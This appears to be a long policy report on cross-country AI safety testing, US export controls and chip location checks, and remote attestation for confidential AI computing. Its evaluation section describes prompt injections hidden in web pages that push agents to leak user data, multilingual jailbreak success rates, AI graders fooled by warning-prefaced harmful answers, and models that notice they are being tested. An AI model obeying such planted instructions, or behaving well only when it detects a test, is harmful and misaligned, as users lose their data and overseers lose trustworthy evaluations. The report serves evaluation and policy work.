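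The language exercise tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in languages such as Telugu as they do in English. Singapore's institute ran the full set of tests, and institutes with native speakers checked the translations and graded the answers. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human graders found 85.1 per cent of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, except on privacy, where the English answers were worse.

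The averages hide some large gaps. In Japan's own tests, these tricks worked on one model 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English. A Japanese bank that chose a customer-service model based on an English test report would have seriously underestimated the risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that attackers can exploit such gaps, and cites the network's joint testing.

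In the agent exercise, models could use simulated tools, such as an email account, to carry out tasks. Some tasks were openly criminal. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a web page with hidden instructions to send the user's data to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the larger model handled about 46 per cent of tasks safely and the smaller one about 23 per cent. Both rates are well below those in the language exercise, although the models and tasks were different.

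Some of the passes came from the models' lack of ability. Canada's institute found that hidden instructions were less likely to work in Farsi than in English, and thought this was because the models were worse at following them in Farsi. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A pass rate from one year could therefore give a buyer false confidence about the next version.

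### Which settings changed the result

Some of the largest differences came from the choice of grader. Human graders in Japan judged 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, but an AI model grading the same answers caught 41 of those 81. The rate of unacceptable answers was therefore about 20 per cent according to the human graders and about 10 per cent according to the AI grader. A common reason for the AI grader's misses was that it accepted answers that opened with a warning, even though they went on to give the harmful information.

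AI graders were usually too lenient, but in one group of 25 English tasks with hidden instructions, the AI grader passed the agent on 7 while Japan's human graders passed it on 21.

Human graders also disagree. When asked how a rogue agent might disable copyright enforcement, one model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer was too vague to help a criminal, but the French grader thought it was detailed enough. In South Korea, some reviewers changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

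Even the way institutes count results can change a reported pass rate. In Seah and colleagues, chapters by different institutes give the larger agent's pass rate in English as 57.1 per cent (Canada), 59.5 per cent (South Korea) and 60 per cent (France). One possible cause is how the institutes treated answers that nobody could classify. An agent that passed 89 of 156 tasks would have a pass rate of 57.1 per cent, but leaving out seven unclassifiable answers would raise it to 59.7 per cent.

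Translation can change the meaning of a prompt. One English prompt was a request for help to "forge" handwriting. The Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds more innocent, and this affected the model's answer. The law can also differ between countries. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright of T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so the model had no copyright reason to refuse a Canadian user.

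The hacking tests were better for isolating the effect of each setting, because the institutes changed one setting at a time. They gave each model ten attempts at every puzzle and set a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

- **Choice of test:** This had the largest effect. One model succeeded in about two-thirds of its attempts at one set of puzzles and about a tenth of its attempts at the other.
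- **Prompt:** Extra instructions on how to reason lowered success slightly. For example, one model's rate on the easier set fell from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent with one version of the prompt. A wider statistical analysis found no significant effect.
- **Tool access:** When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the models often found another way to run them. Success fell only slightly, but on the easier puzzles one model used 13 times as many tokens and the other 120 times as many. An institute with a much tighter token limit might have recorded a larger fall.
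- **Temperature:** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it clearly hurt one model but not the other, whose remaining settings already limited randomness. The report's closing list of findings mixes up the two models, so someone who read only that list would adjust the wrong one.

Some failures were not caused by the models. In one puzzle, the models were instructed to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail.

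Results also depend on the scoring rule. On the easier set, one model solved 45 of the 79 puzzles in some attempts but not in others. An institute that reported average success would therefore give a much lower figure than one that counted a puzzle as solved if any of the ten attempts worked. The average is more useful to a company that wants a reliable assistant, but counting any success may be better for judging danger, since a hacker may need to succeed only once.

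### Could chance explain the gap?

Suppose the Canadian and Japanese institutes give the same 156 tasks to the same model. The Canadian institute reports 89 passes (57.1 per cent) and the Japanese institute reports 73 (46.8 per cent). These results are invented, but the agent exercise did use 156 tasks per language.

The usual first check treats each institute's tasks as a separate random sample. The standard error of the gap, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

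√(0.571 × 0.429 / 156 + 0.468 × 0.532 / 156) ≈ 0.056, or 5.6 percentage points

If chance were the only cause, the gap would be within 1.96 standard errors, or about 11 points, 95 per cent of the time. The actual gap is 10.3 points, so chance could explain it by this test. If each institute had used 1,000 tasks and got the same percentages, the limit would be about 4.4 points, and chance would be a poor explanation.

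However, the institutes used the same tasks, so neither can have had an easier set by luck. A better check uses only the tasks on which their results differed. If their methods were equivalent, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour Canada as Japan. The table shows two ways the same totals could arise.

| Passed only in Canada | Passed only in Japan | Same result in both | How often chance would produce a split at least this uneven |
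|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 132 | About 1 time in 650 |
| 46 | 30 | 80 | About 1 time in 12 |

In the first case, the cause is almost certainly something other than chance, perhaps a stricter grader in Japan. In the second case, the model may simply have answered many tasks differently each time. A ministry in Kenya that received only the two percentages could not tell these cases apart, so it would need the result for every task.

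Running each task several times would also help. In the hacking tests, uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. The agent exercise ran each task only once per model and language, and Seah and colleagues warn that a difference of two percentage points amounts to only about three tasks. Repetition does not correct a biased grader, such as an AI grader that accepts every answer beginning with a warning.

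### What a second government would need

The network published its first guidance on best practice in 2026, when members met in Seoul. It does not appear to have published a new joint exercise that year. UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance is for outside evaluators and covers how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records. It doesn't oblige any government to accept a result. For that, two governments would have to settle at least five things:

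| What to settle | What could go wrong | What the second government should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | One institute corrects a faulty puzzle and the other does not | The exact version of the model, questions, translations and tools |
| Access level | One institute tests the model with its filters on, the other with them off | A statement of what the testers could see, change and switch off |
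| Scoring | One institute reports the average and the other counts any success | The grading instructions, and a sample of answers to grade itself |
| Uncertainty | A small gap looks like a real difference | The number of runs and the result for every task |
| Secrecy | The questions are too dangerous to publish | A confidential way to inspect or repeat the test |

Access matters most for hosted models. CAISI's tests of Anthropic's safeguards in June 2026, for example, would not be comparable with a test of the same model without its filters. The Singapore institute recommends testing the whole system people will use, not just the model. A hospital would learn more from a test that included its own software and instructions, but a hospital in another country could reuse less of the result.

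Secrecy is the hardest of the five to settle. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible about their aims and methods but withhold sensitive details, such as working jailbreaks and questions about biological weapons. Publishing these could help an attacker, and it could spoil the test because a developer might train its next model on the questions, deliberately or not. But a foreign government can't judge how good the questions were without seeing them. Institutes could exchange them in confidence, and the receiving institute could rerun a random tenth of the tasks to check the results. That would work better between two members of the network than between an institute and a private buyer.

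Even a repeatable test may mislead if the model recognises it. In the agent exercise, at least seven of the two models' English responses showed that the model had noticed the simulation. One model, asked to invent an identity and apply for an American social security number, did so and advised the user to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". A model that notices a test may behave differently in real use, so a foreign buyer cannot assume that good behaviour in the test will continue. Repeating the test at a second laboratory would not solve this, because the model could recognise it there too. Seah and colleagues recommend more realistic tools, which might help.

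### Three groups that could write the standard

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) considers how the institutes could turn their expertise into standards. It compares three groups of countries by how fast they could work, how widely others would accept the result, and how much technical expertise they would have.

| Group | Speed | Legitimacy | Expertise | Example of a suitable standard |
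|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded states that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for advanced models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All states, through the ISO/IEC committee on AI | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for explaining how a model works |

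The paper recommends using all three, with the institutes keeping the work consistent. Like-minded states could agree on thresholds more easily because they accept similar risks. Talks with China would focus on building trust. The ISO/IEC committee would handle terminology and technical compatibility, which need the widest participation. These ratings are the paper's judgements and are not based on data, but they fit much of what has happened since.

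The like-minded group has made the most progress, though not on thresholds. The network's guidance explains how to measure a model but leaves others to set the pass mark. The paper said most institutes would need a broader mandate and more staff to write standards. Commerce Secretary Lutnick gave CAISI such a mandate in June 2025, when he told it to help industry develop voluntary standards. The United States was absent from the 2025 exercises but still influenced the network's guidance, which builds on a NIST document, AI 800-2.

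China has not joined the network, and NIST reports that CAISI has itself evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, warn that joint work between rivals could reveal sensitive information or help one side improve its own models. For example, the questions used to test whether a model can help with biological or nuclear weapons may themselves contain secrets. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared protocols and ways of verifying claims about AI more suitable subjects, and point out that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on methods of nuclear verification during the Cold War. American and Chinese institutes could perhaps agree on how to record a test and report its uncertainty without showing each other their most sensitive questions.

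The 2024 paper suggested that, for worldwide standards, the like-minded group could write a text first and then submit it to the ISO/IEC committee. The adoption route in the current ISO/IEC rules would allow this. The guidance on comparing results would be a good candidate, because laboratories in Brazil or China need to report their grading methods as much as those in Britain do.

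## American chips abroad: security conditions and location checks

The security conditions that the US government attaches to exported AI chips mostly concern who may use the chips and where, whereas AI institutes test what a model does. The conditions are mainly meant to keep advanced computing power away from China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The government has tried three ways of doing this, and Congress is close to adding a fourth, a requirement to check whether exported chips have been diverted.

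| Arrangement | What it protects | Who checks | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 (never enforced) | Approved data centres and certain model weights | The US Commerce Department | Documents and site visits |
| Gulf agreements, from 2024 | Chips in particular Emirati and Saudi data centres | The companies, their consultants and the US government | Contract and licence terms, with some technical monitoring |
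| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Computing power that customers rent from abroad | The chip exporter first, then the Commerce Department | Records about customers and their owners |

### The diffusion rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the AI diffusion rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), revised the controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, companies and countries willing to accept safety and security measures would get access to the best American models and to large clusters of chips.

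A data-centre operator could apply to become a "validated end user", an approved customer that doesn't need a separate licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had opened this status to data centres a few months earlier, and the diffusion rule attached stricter conditions to it. CustomsMobile, a website that reprints trade regulations, still listed those conditions in August 2026. An operator had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country, or on equipment that the US telecoms regulator considers a security risk. It also had to give 60 days' notice before moving chips.

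An operator could prove most of this with purchase records and inventories, which American officials could check against what they found on a visit. The officials would have learned a lot about a building and its suppliers from these conditions, but nothing about whether the models running there were safe.

BIS never tested the system in practice. Companies did not have to comply with most of the rule until 15 May 2025, and the baseline security duties for approved data centres would have started only on 15 January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells (2025). On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

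### Separate terms for the Gulf

The largest buyers in the Gulf have negotiated their own terms. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati AI company G42 in April 2024, the two companies gave the American and Emirati governments binding security assurances. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements.

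Few details of those requirements are public. Alvarez & Marsal's account of continuous monitoring suggests that some of the evidence is technical. But the duty to produce that evidence comes from contracts and licences, and a bank in Abu Dhabi that rents computing power from G42 has no right to see it.

American rules for the UAE have since moved from licences towards trusted status. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) describes a July 2026 rule under which most buyers in the UAE still need a licence for advanced chips, but approved ones do not. Emirati government agencies and eight American companies, including Microsoft, are approved. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are approved for 270 days, until about April 2027. After that they must become "U.S. companies" or apply to BIS, which will consider their compliance capabilities and track record.

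An approved company without a licence has no licence conditions, so much depends on what BIS asks for when it approves a company. The reasons for the change were largely political. BIS's announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cites the UAE's defence partnership with the United States and its support for Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. The UAE is now the only country in its export-control group that does not belong to the multilateral control regimes, according to The Straits Times' *US makes it easier to export certain military items*. Saudi Arabia is not in the group, so Humain presumably still needs licences.

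This is a reasonable way to treat a military partner, but other countries can copy little of it. If Brazil wanted the same access, it could adopt every security measure G42 has and still lack the UAE's relationship with Washington.

### The November 2026 rule follows the computing power

A Chinese company that can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet doesn't need to smuggle one. BIS closed part of this gap on 19 November 2026 with an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public can still comment on it. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026, RIN 0694-AK50) also formally removes the diffusion rule. In its announcement, BIS (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council for the new rule, which BIS did not write itself.

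Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to a company headquartered in an embargoed country or Macau, or one whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores nearly 16,000, so about 750 of them reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch.

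Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre near Kuala Lumpur with 4,000 H100s that it bought legally in 2025. In 2027 it rents 500 of them to a Chinese company and 300 to a Singaporean contractor. The 500 chips alone are below the threshold. But if the contractor is training a model for the same Chinese company, the total is 800 chips, or about 12.7 million units, and the Malaysian operator needs a licence even though the chips have not moved. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers such later changes of use, and that the operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work between two sites networked to act as one.

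Exporters do most of the initial checking. They must obtain information about how the data centre vets its customers, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls those customers. Holland & Knight point out that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters must keep records of these checks. They must also warn buyers who receive chips without a licence that a later change of use may require one.

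The evidence therefore consists almost entirely of company registers, customer contracts and answers to questionnaires. The Singaporean contractor could lie about its client, and the chips would provide no evidence of the lie. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers may need to know their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information. In the example, the Malaysian operator would have to ask the contractor whose model it was training, and the contractor might have promised its client confidentiality.

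The rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that suggests products in an online shop. The exception doesn't cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). Data centres that were already serving covered customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

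Chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence even if no Chinese customer is involved, because BIS thinks smugglers are more likely to divert chips from those countries. Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt if the exporter files the required reports. So Microsoft could expand its data centre near Kuala Lumpur more easily than its Malaysian competitor could, regardless of how good each company's physical security and customer checks are. BIS will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or downgrade their export status.

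Part of the rule concerns past arrangements. BIS says its older controls always applied when an embargoed company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight says companies that had read those controls more narrowly should report themselves, while Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past arrangements contestable. Even before the rule, Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026) described data centres, their customers and their suppliers as on the front lines of national security law.

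### How a chip can show where it is

A smuggler who moves chips from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen can keep sending tidy inventories to the exporter. A location check is harder to fake, because it relies on the time a signal takes to travel. It works like this:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, called a challenge.
2. The chip signs the number with a private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
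3. The landmark checks the signature with the matching public key and notes how long the round trip took.
4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the landmark:

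maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Radio and laser links through the air are faster than fibre, and a smuggler might build one. A cautious verifier would therefore use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond, and conclude only that the chip is within 1,500 km. The chip is probably much closer than either limit, because cables take detours and the chip needs time to compute the signature.

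The check gives only a maximum distance, because anyone can delay a reply to make a chip look farther away, but nobody can make a signal travel faster than light. The smuggler can't prepare the answer in advance because the challenge is random. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could forward the challenge to the chip in Shenzhen, but this would save no time because the signature would still have to come back from Shenzhen.

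The next table gives an example for a landmark in Singapore, which is about 310 km from Kuala Lumpur and 2,600 km from Shenzhen. It uses an invented 6-millisecond reply and converts time to distance using the speed of light in fibre.

| Situation | Round trip | What the landmark concludes |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is in Kuala Lumpur | 6 ms | It is within 600 km, so it can't be in Shenzhen |
| The chip is in Kuala Lumpur, but a network fault adds 20 ms | 26 ms | It is within 2,600 km, so it could be in Shenzhen |
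| A smuggler has moved the chip to Shenzhen | At least 26 ms | It is within 2,600 km at best, so it could be in Shenzhen |
| The chip is in Shenzhen, but a computer in Kuala Lumpur has a copy of its key | 6 ms | It is within 600 km, which is false |

The second and third results are identical, so a slow reply is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. The landmark could repeat the test at a quieter time, since one fast reply is enough to clear the chip. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, a signal needs about 17 milliseconds to reach Shenzhen and return, so any genuine reply faster than that rules the city out.

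The last row shows the method's main weakness. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say the main security problem is protecting the private key, because someone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. The timing would still be correct, but it would show where the key is, not the chip. One design they mention puts the key in a separate processor added beside the chip. A smuggler who could detach that processor might leave it in Kuala Lumpur and ship the rest. Scher and Thiergart therefore say that chips probably need better protection against tampering before anyone relies on such checks. A state intelligence service would have far more money and expertise for extracting keys than an ordinary smuggling ring.

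Good public measurements of how accurately this works on AI chips are hard to find, so these estimates rest on arithmetic. Each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the distance limit in fibre. Measurements from a landmark in Singapore could therefore easily show whether a chip was in Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen, but they could not easily show whether it was in Singapore or just across the water in Johor, Malaysia. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, a distance that adds 1.4 milliseconds to a round trip. More landmarks would help, because the chip must lie within the distance limit from each one, but ordinary network delays can easily exceed a millisecond or two.

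The low-tech alternative is to send inspectors to count chips and install security cameras, which Scher and Thiergart say governments could start doing immediately if they had access to the data centres. Remote checks don't require that access and could be limited to revealing a chip's general location. A data-centre operator worried about industrial espionage might therefore prefer hourly remote checks to monthly visits from foreign inspectors.

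The operator still has to trust whoever runs the landmarks, because they could falsely claim that a reply was late or never arrived. If Singapore, Japan and the United States each ran some, the operator could compare their results, and no single government would control the evidence. A coalition such as Pax Silica could take this on as a small, practical project.

### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

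Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has part of this technology. In December 2025 it announced optional monitoring software that a data-centre owner can install to track its own chips, including their location. The software reportedly uses the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers as one clue to where a chip is. An honest operator could use it to find missing equipment or reassure an exporter, but a smuggler would not install it.

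A compulsory check would need a law or an export condition. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make such a check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, shortly after US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China.

The bill's sponsors present it as a location-verification law, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but the committee's text is more flexible. It would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports that allows reliable checks for illegal diversion, "to the maximum extent practicable". The mechanism could be physical or implemented in software, firmware or hardware.

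Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could choose between inspections, company statements, and signals that reveal a chip's location. These provide very different evidence, and if Commerce accepted company statements, the "mechanism" might be little more than a signed form. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version of the bill as light regulation. The bill would not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or remote shutdown, could count existing business practices as security mechanisms, and would let the commerce secretary waive some rules that would harm American competitiveness. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

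Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An operator who knew that inspectors came every June could bring the missing chips back in May. Rehman has no legal training, but the criticism rests on the wording of the bill and seems right. Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the detailed rules. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long for such a fast-changing technology.

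In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when MIT Technology Review asked about it, according to Newsroom America. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account is plausible because the basic method needs only a signing key, some servers and a clock. Even if Nvidia can do it, the association could be right that nobody had tested the method against well-funded smugglers.

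Support for tighter controls grew in November 2026 amid a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and allegations that Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer based in Singapore, had helped supply restricted chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the background. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that on 3 December the last senior lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law, but it had not done so by 5 December. If it passes in December, Commerce will have until about December 2027 to impose the first requirement.

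### Reporting a location and switching off a chip

A foreign buyer may see a compulsory location check as a back door, a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. China made this objection on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking features and to claims that Nvidia already had the technology to locate chips and shut them down remotely.

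Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, off-switches or spyware. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued a few days later that building such features into hardware would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He also rejected the comparison with phones that owners can find or wipe after a theft, because the owners choose to use those functions.

Both sides had other interests in the dispute. China wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, and Nvidia wanted to keep selling in China without losing support in Washington. Nvidia's denial was only a supplier's declaration, which a buyer could hardly check. But the argument about hackers is sound for any feature that can stop a chip, because anyone who stole the means to use it could stop thousands of chips at once.

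A location check doesn't need such a feature. It helps to separate three things that a chip could do:

| Function | What passes over the network | What an abuser could do |
|---|---|---|
| Report a location | A challenge and a signed reply | Learn roughly where the chip is |
| Limit use | An instruction about permitted work or connections | Prevent the operator from training a large model |
| Disable the chip | A command to stop, or no permission to continue | Shut down the data centre |

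Some proposals go beyond the first function. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that could control which other chips a chip communicates with. Such control could enforce a treaty limit on training, but it would also give an outside party real power over the operator's machines.

The three functions can also merge in practice. Suppose a chip reports its location every day and works only if its last report was satisfactory. If the landmarks go offline, or a government has them stop responding, the chip stops without anyone sending it a command. A European ministry that remembers the June 2026 suspension would have good reason to reject that design. A chip that kept working after a failed check would be much less threatening, and the failure would instead lead to a phone call, an inspection or a refusal to sell more chips.

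Buyers could ask for this separation in their contracts. They could require published code for the location-check software, and independent tests showing that the chips keep running when the checks fail. They would still have to watch for updates, because the manufacturer could later add a new function to a chip's built-in software.

Even without an off-switch, the United States has leverage over a data centre that needs spare parts, software support and the next generation of chips. Withholding these would take effect much more slowly than a remote shutdown. A hospital whose supplier could get no new chips would have months or years to find another supplier.

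### Whom the checks reassure

In all these arrangements the United States writes the rule, American companies or officials do most of the checking, and the buyer sends the evidence to the seller's country. If the chips near Kuala Lumpur respond quickly and nobody has copied their keys, the exporter can tell that they haven't gone to Shenzhen. But a location check would not catch the Singaporean contractor who trains a model for a Chinese company on those chips, because they are still in Malaysia. The November rule addresses that problem through paperwork, so both controls are necessary.

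The buyer gets access to chips, which it may value more than any certificate. If location checks persuaded BIS to approve shipments faster, a Malaysian operator could reasonably accept them for that reason alone. But location checks provide very little evidence about safety. A hospital in Kuala Lumpur might rent a diagnostic model that misses one tumour in five, even though the chip it runs on has passed every location check.

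Buyers could also use this method to help check where their data is processed. A health ministry that requires patients' records to stay in Malaysia could run its own landmark there and time the replies from the supplier's chips. A fast reply would show that a chip with the right key was nearby, but not that this chip was processing the records. To establish that, the ministry would also need remote attestation, a signed report from the hardware of what it is running.

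## Remote attestation: proving what runs on a server in another country

In remote attestation, hardware produces a signed report of what it is running. This is probably the closest existing match for the "provable technical controls" that Scott and Pan want, and it can protect the buyer as well as the seller.

Suppose the Portuguese health ministry wants to use an American model to summarise patients' records. A local hosting company runs the servers in a data centre near Lisbon. The ministry wants proof that the servers run only approved software and that the hosting company can't read the records. The developer wants to keep its model weights secret from the ministry and the hosting company.

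Ordinary encryption protects files stored on a disk or crossing a network. But a processor has to decrypt them before it can work on them, and someone who controls the server can normally copy them then. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's operator. The confidential computing that the Institute for Progress wanted for its evaluation toolkit is based on TEEs.

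The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has published a shared vocabulary for attestation. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023) calls the server the "attester", whoever examines its evidence the "verifier", and whoever acts on the result the "relying party". The Lisbon servers have two relying parties, because the ministry holds the records and the developer holds the weights. The document is not a formal standard, but engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Huawei helped write it, so American and Chinese companies already share some terminology.

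### From a key in the chip to a key for the records

Nvidia has published few technical details of how its chips produce their reports. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, worked out much of the process for the H100 by intercepting traffic between Nvidia's software and the chip. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *EnclaveX*, built a system on the H200 that also releases decryption keys at the end. Together they describe this sequence:

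1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip. Nobody can change it, and only a security component inside the chip can use it.
2. When the server starts, the chip checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware (built-in software) before running it. It also takes "measurements", which are hashes of the firmware and settings.
3. The chip combines its permanent secret with firmware measurements to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
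4. The verifier sends a fresh random number, as in a location check.
5. The chip sends back a signed report with the random number and its measurements.
6. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates, which runs from the signing key through the chip's permanent key to Nvidia's root certificate. It also asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of them.
7. The verifier downloads Nvidia's approved measurements for that version of the firmware and driver, and compares them with the report.
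8. If everything matches, the ministry releases the key to the records and the developer releases the key to the weights.

Without the random number, the hosting company could record a good report, alter the software and then send the old report. The verifier also uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate, because a tampered driver on the server could supply a false one.

### Joining two kinds of report

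An AI server usually has one or two general processors, made by Intel or AMD, and several graphics chips that do most of the model's arithmetic. The patients' records pass through a general processor first, so that processor runs a "confidential virtual machine", a protected computer within the computer, and produces its own report. Intel (2026) advises customers to check both this report and the graphics chip's, because a graphics chip alone is not a complete trusted execution environment.

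The processor builds its report in layers. Code that nobody can alter measures the program that starts the operating system, and that program measures the operating system before handing over control. The operating system can then measure the application. Suppose someone at the hosting company adds a line of code that copies every patient's record to a second file. The application's hash no longer matches the approved value, so the server receives neither key and holds only encrypted files.

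The measurements also have to cover the application itself. Schambach and colleagues point out that data centres often manage their programs with Kubernetes, software whose administrators can open a session inside a confidential virtual machine and read what is there. A report covering only the virtual machine would still look normal. Their system gives keys only to the measured application and stops the operating system from copying out the application's memory.

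Intel's verification service collects the evidence from both kinds of chip. It checks the processor's report itself, sends the graphics chips' reports to Nvidia's service, and returns one signed result that covers up to eight graphics chips.

The combined evidence should also show that the chips belong to the same server. Otherwise the hosting company could pair a genuine processor report with a report from a graphics chip elsewhere that passes the check. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia, proposes a common format for the joint result. The format includes a field showing whether the parts are provably bound together. Under the paper's all-or-nothing rule, the ministry should release no keys if seven graphics chips pass and the eighth fails. Anyone who adds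 a chip later has to repeat the whole check.

The format is still a draft, and the engineers wrote it for Microsoft's own cloud. It assumes that graphics chips don't pass confidential data directly to one another. The largest models normally need several chips working closely together, so the draft might not cover the model the ministry wants most.

### Systems in use

Nvidia introduced the first commercial confidential computing for graphics chips with the generation that includes the H100. Customers can switch it on without rewriting their programs. Nvidia also offers a cloud service that verifies the attestation evidence. This saves customers from building their own verifier, but it means the maker of the chips also judges the evidence about them.

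Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. The phone encrypts a request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Apple also publishes the software for outside researchers to inspect. To run a special version that spied on one customer, Apple would have to list it in the log, where researchers could notice it.

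Apple controls the chips, the servers and the software, so the Portuguese ministry could not copy the whole arrangement with an American model and a local host, but it could adopt the idea of a public log. If the developer had to list the hash of every approved version in it, the ministry could see whether Portugal was getting the same software as other customers.

### What it costs in speed

Confidential computing slows servers, but measurements of the slowdown differ widely. Chrapek and Copik (2025) found in *Confidential LLM Inference* that language models on the H100 produced 4 to 8 per cent less output per second. Schambach and colleagues measured a loss of 35 to 63 per cent on the H200. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured a loss on the newer B200 of 1 to 3 per cent with good settings and 30 to 40 per cent with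 poor ones.

Asad and Grunseid attribute the delay to the encrypted connections between chips and say that confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic. Every command the processor sends to a graphics chip takes at least 12 microseconds longer. In one test, a program sent 181 separate commands for each step of its work, and confidential mode made each step take 2.4 times as long. When the program bundled those commands, the extra time fell to 4 per cent.

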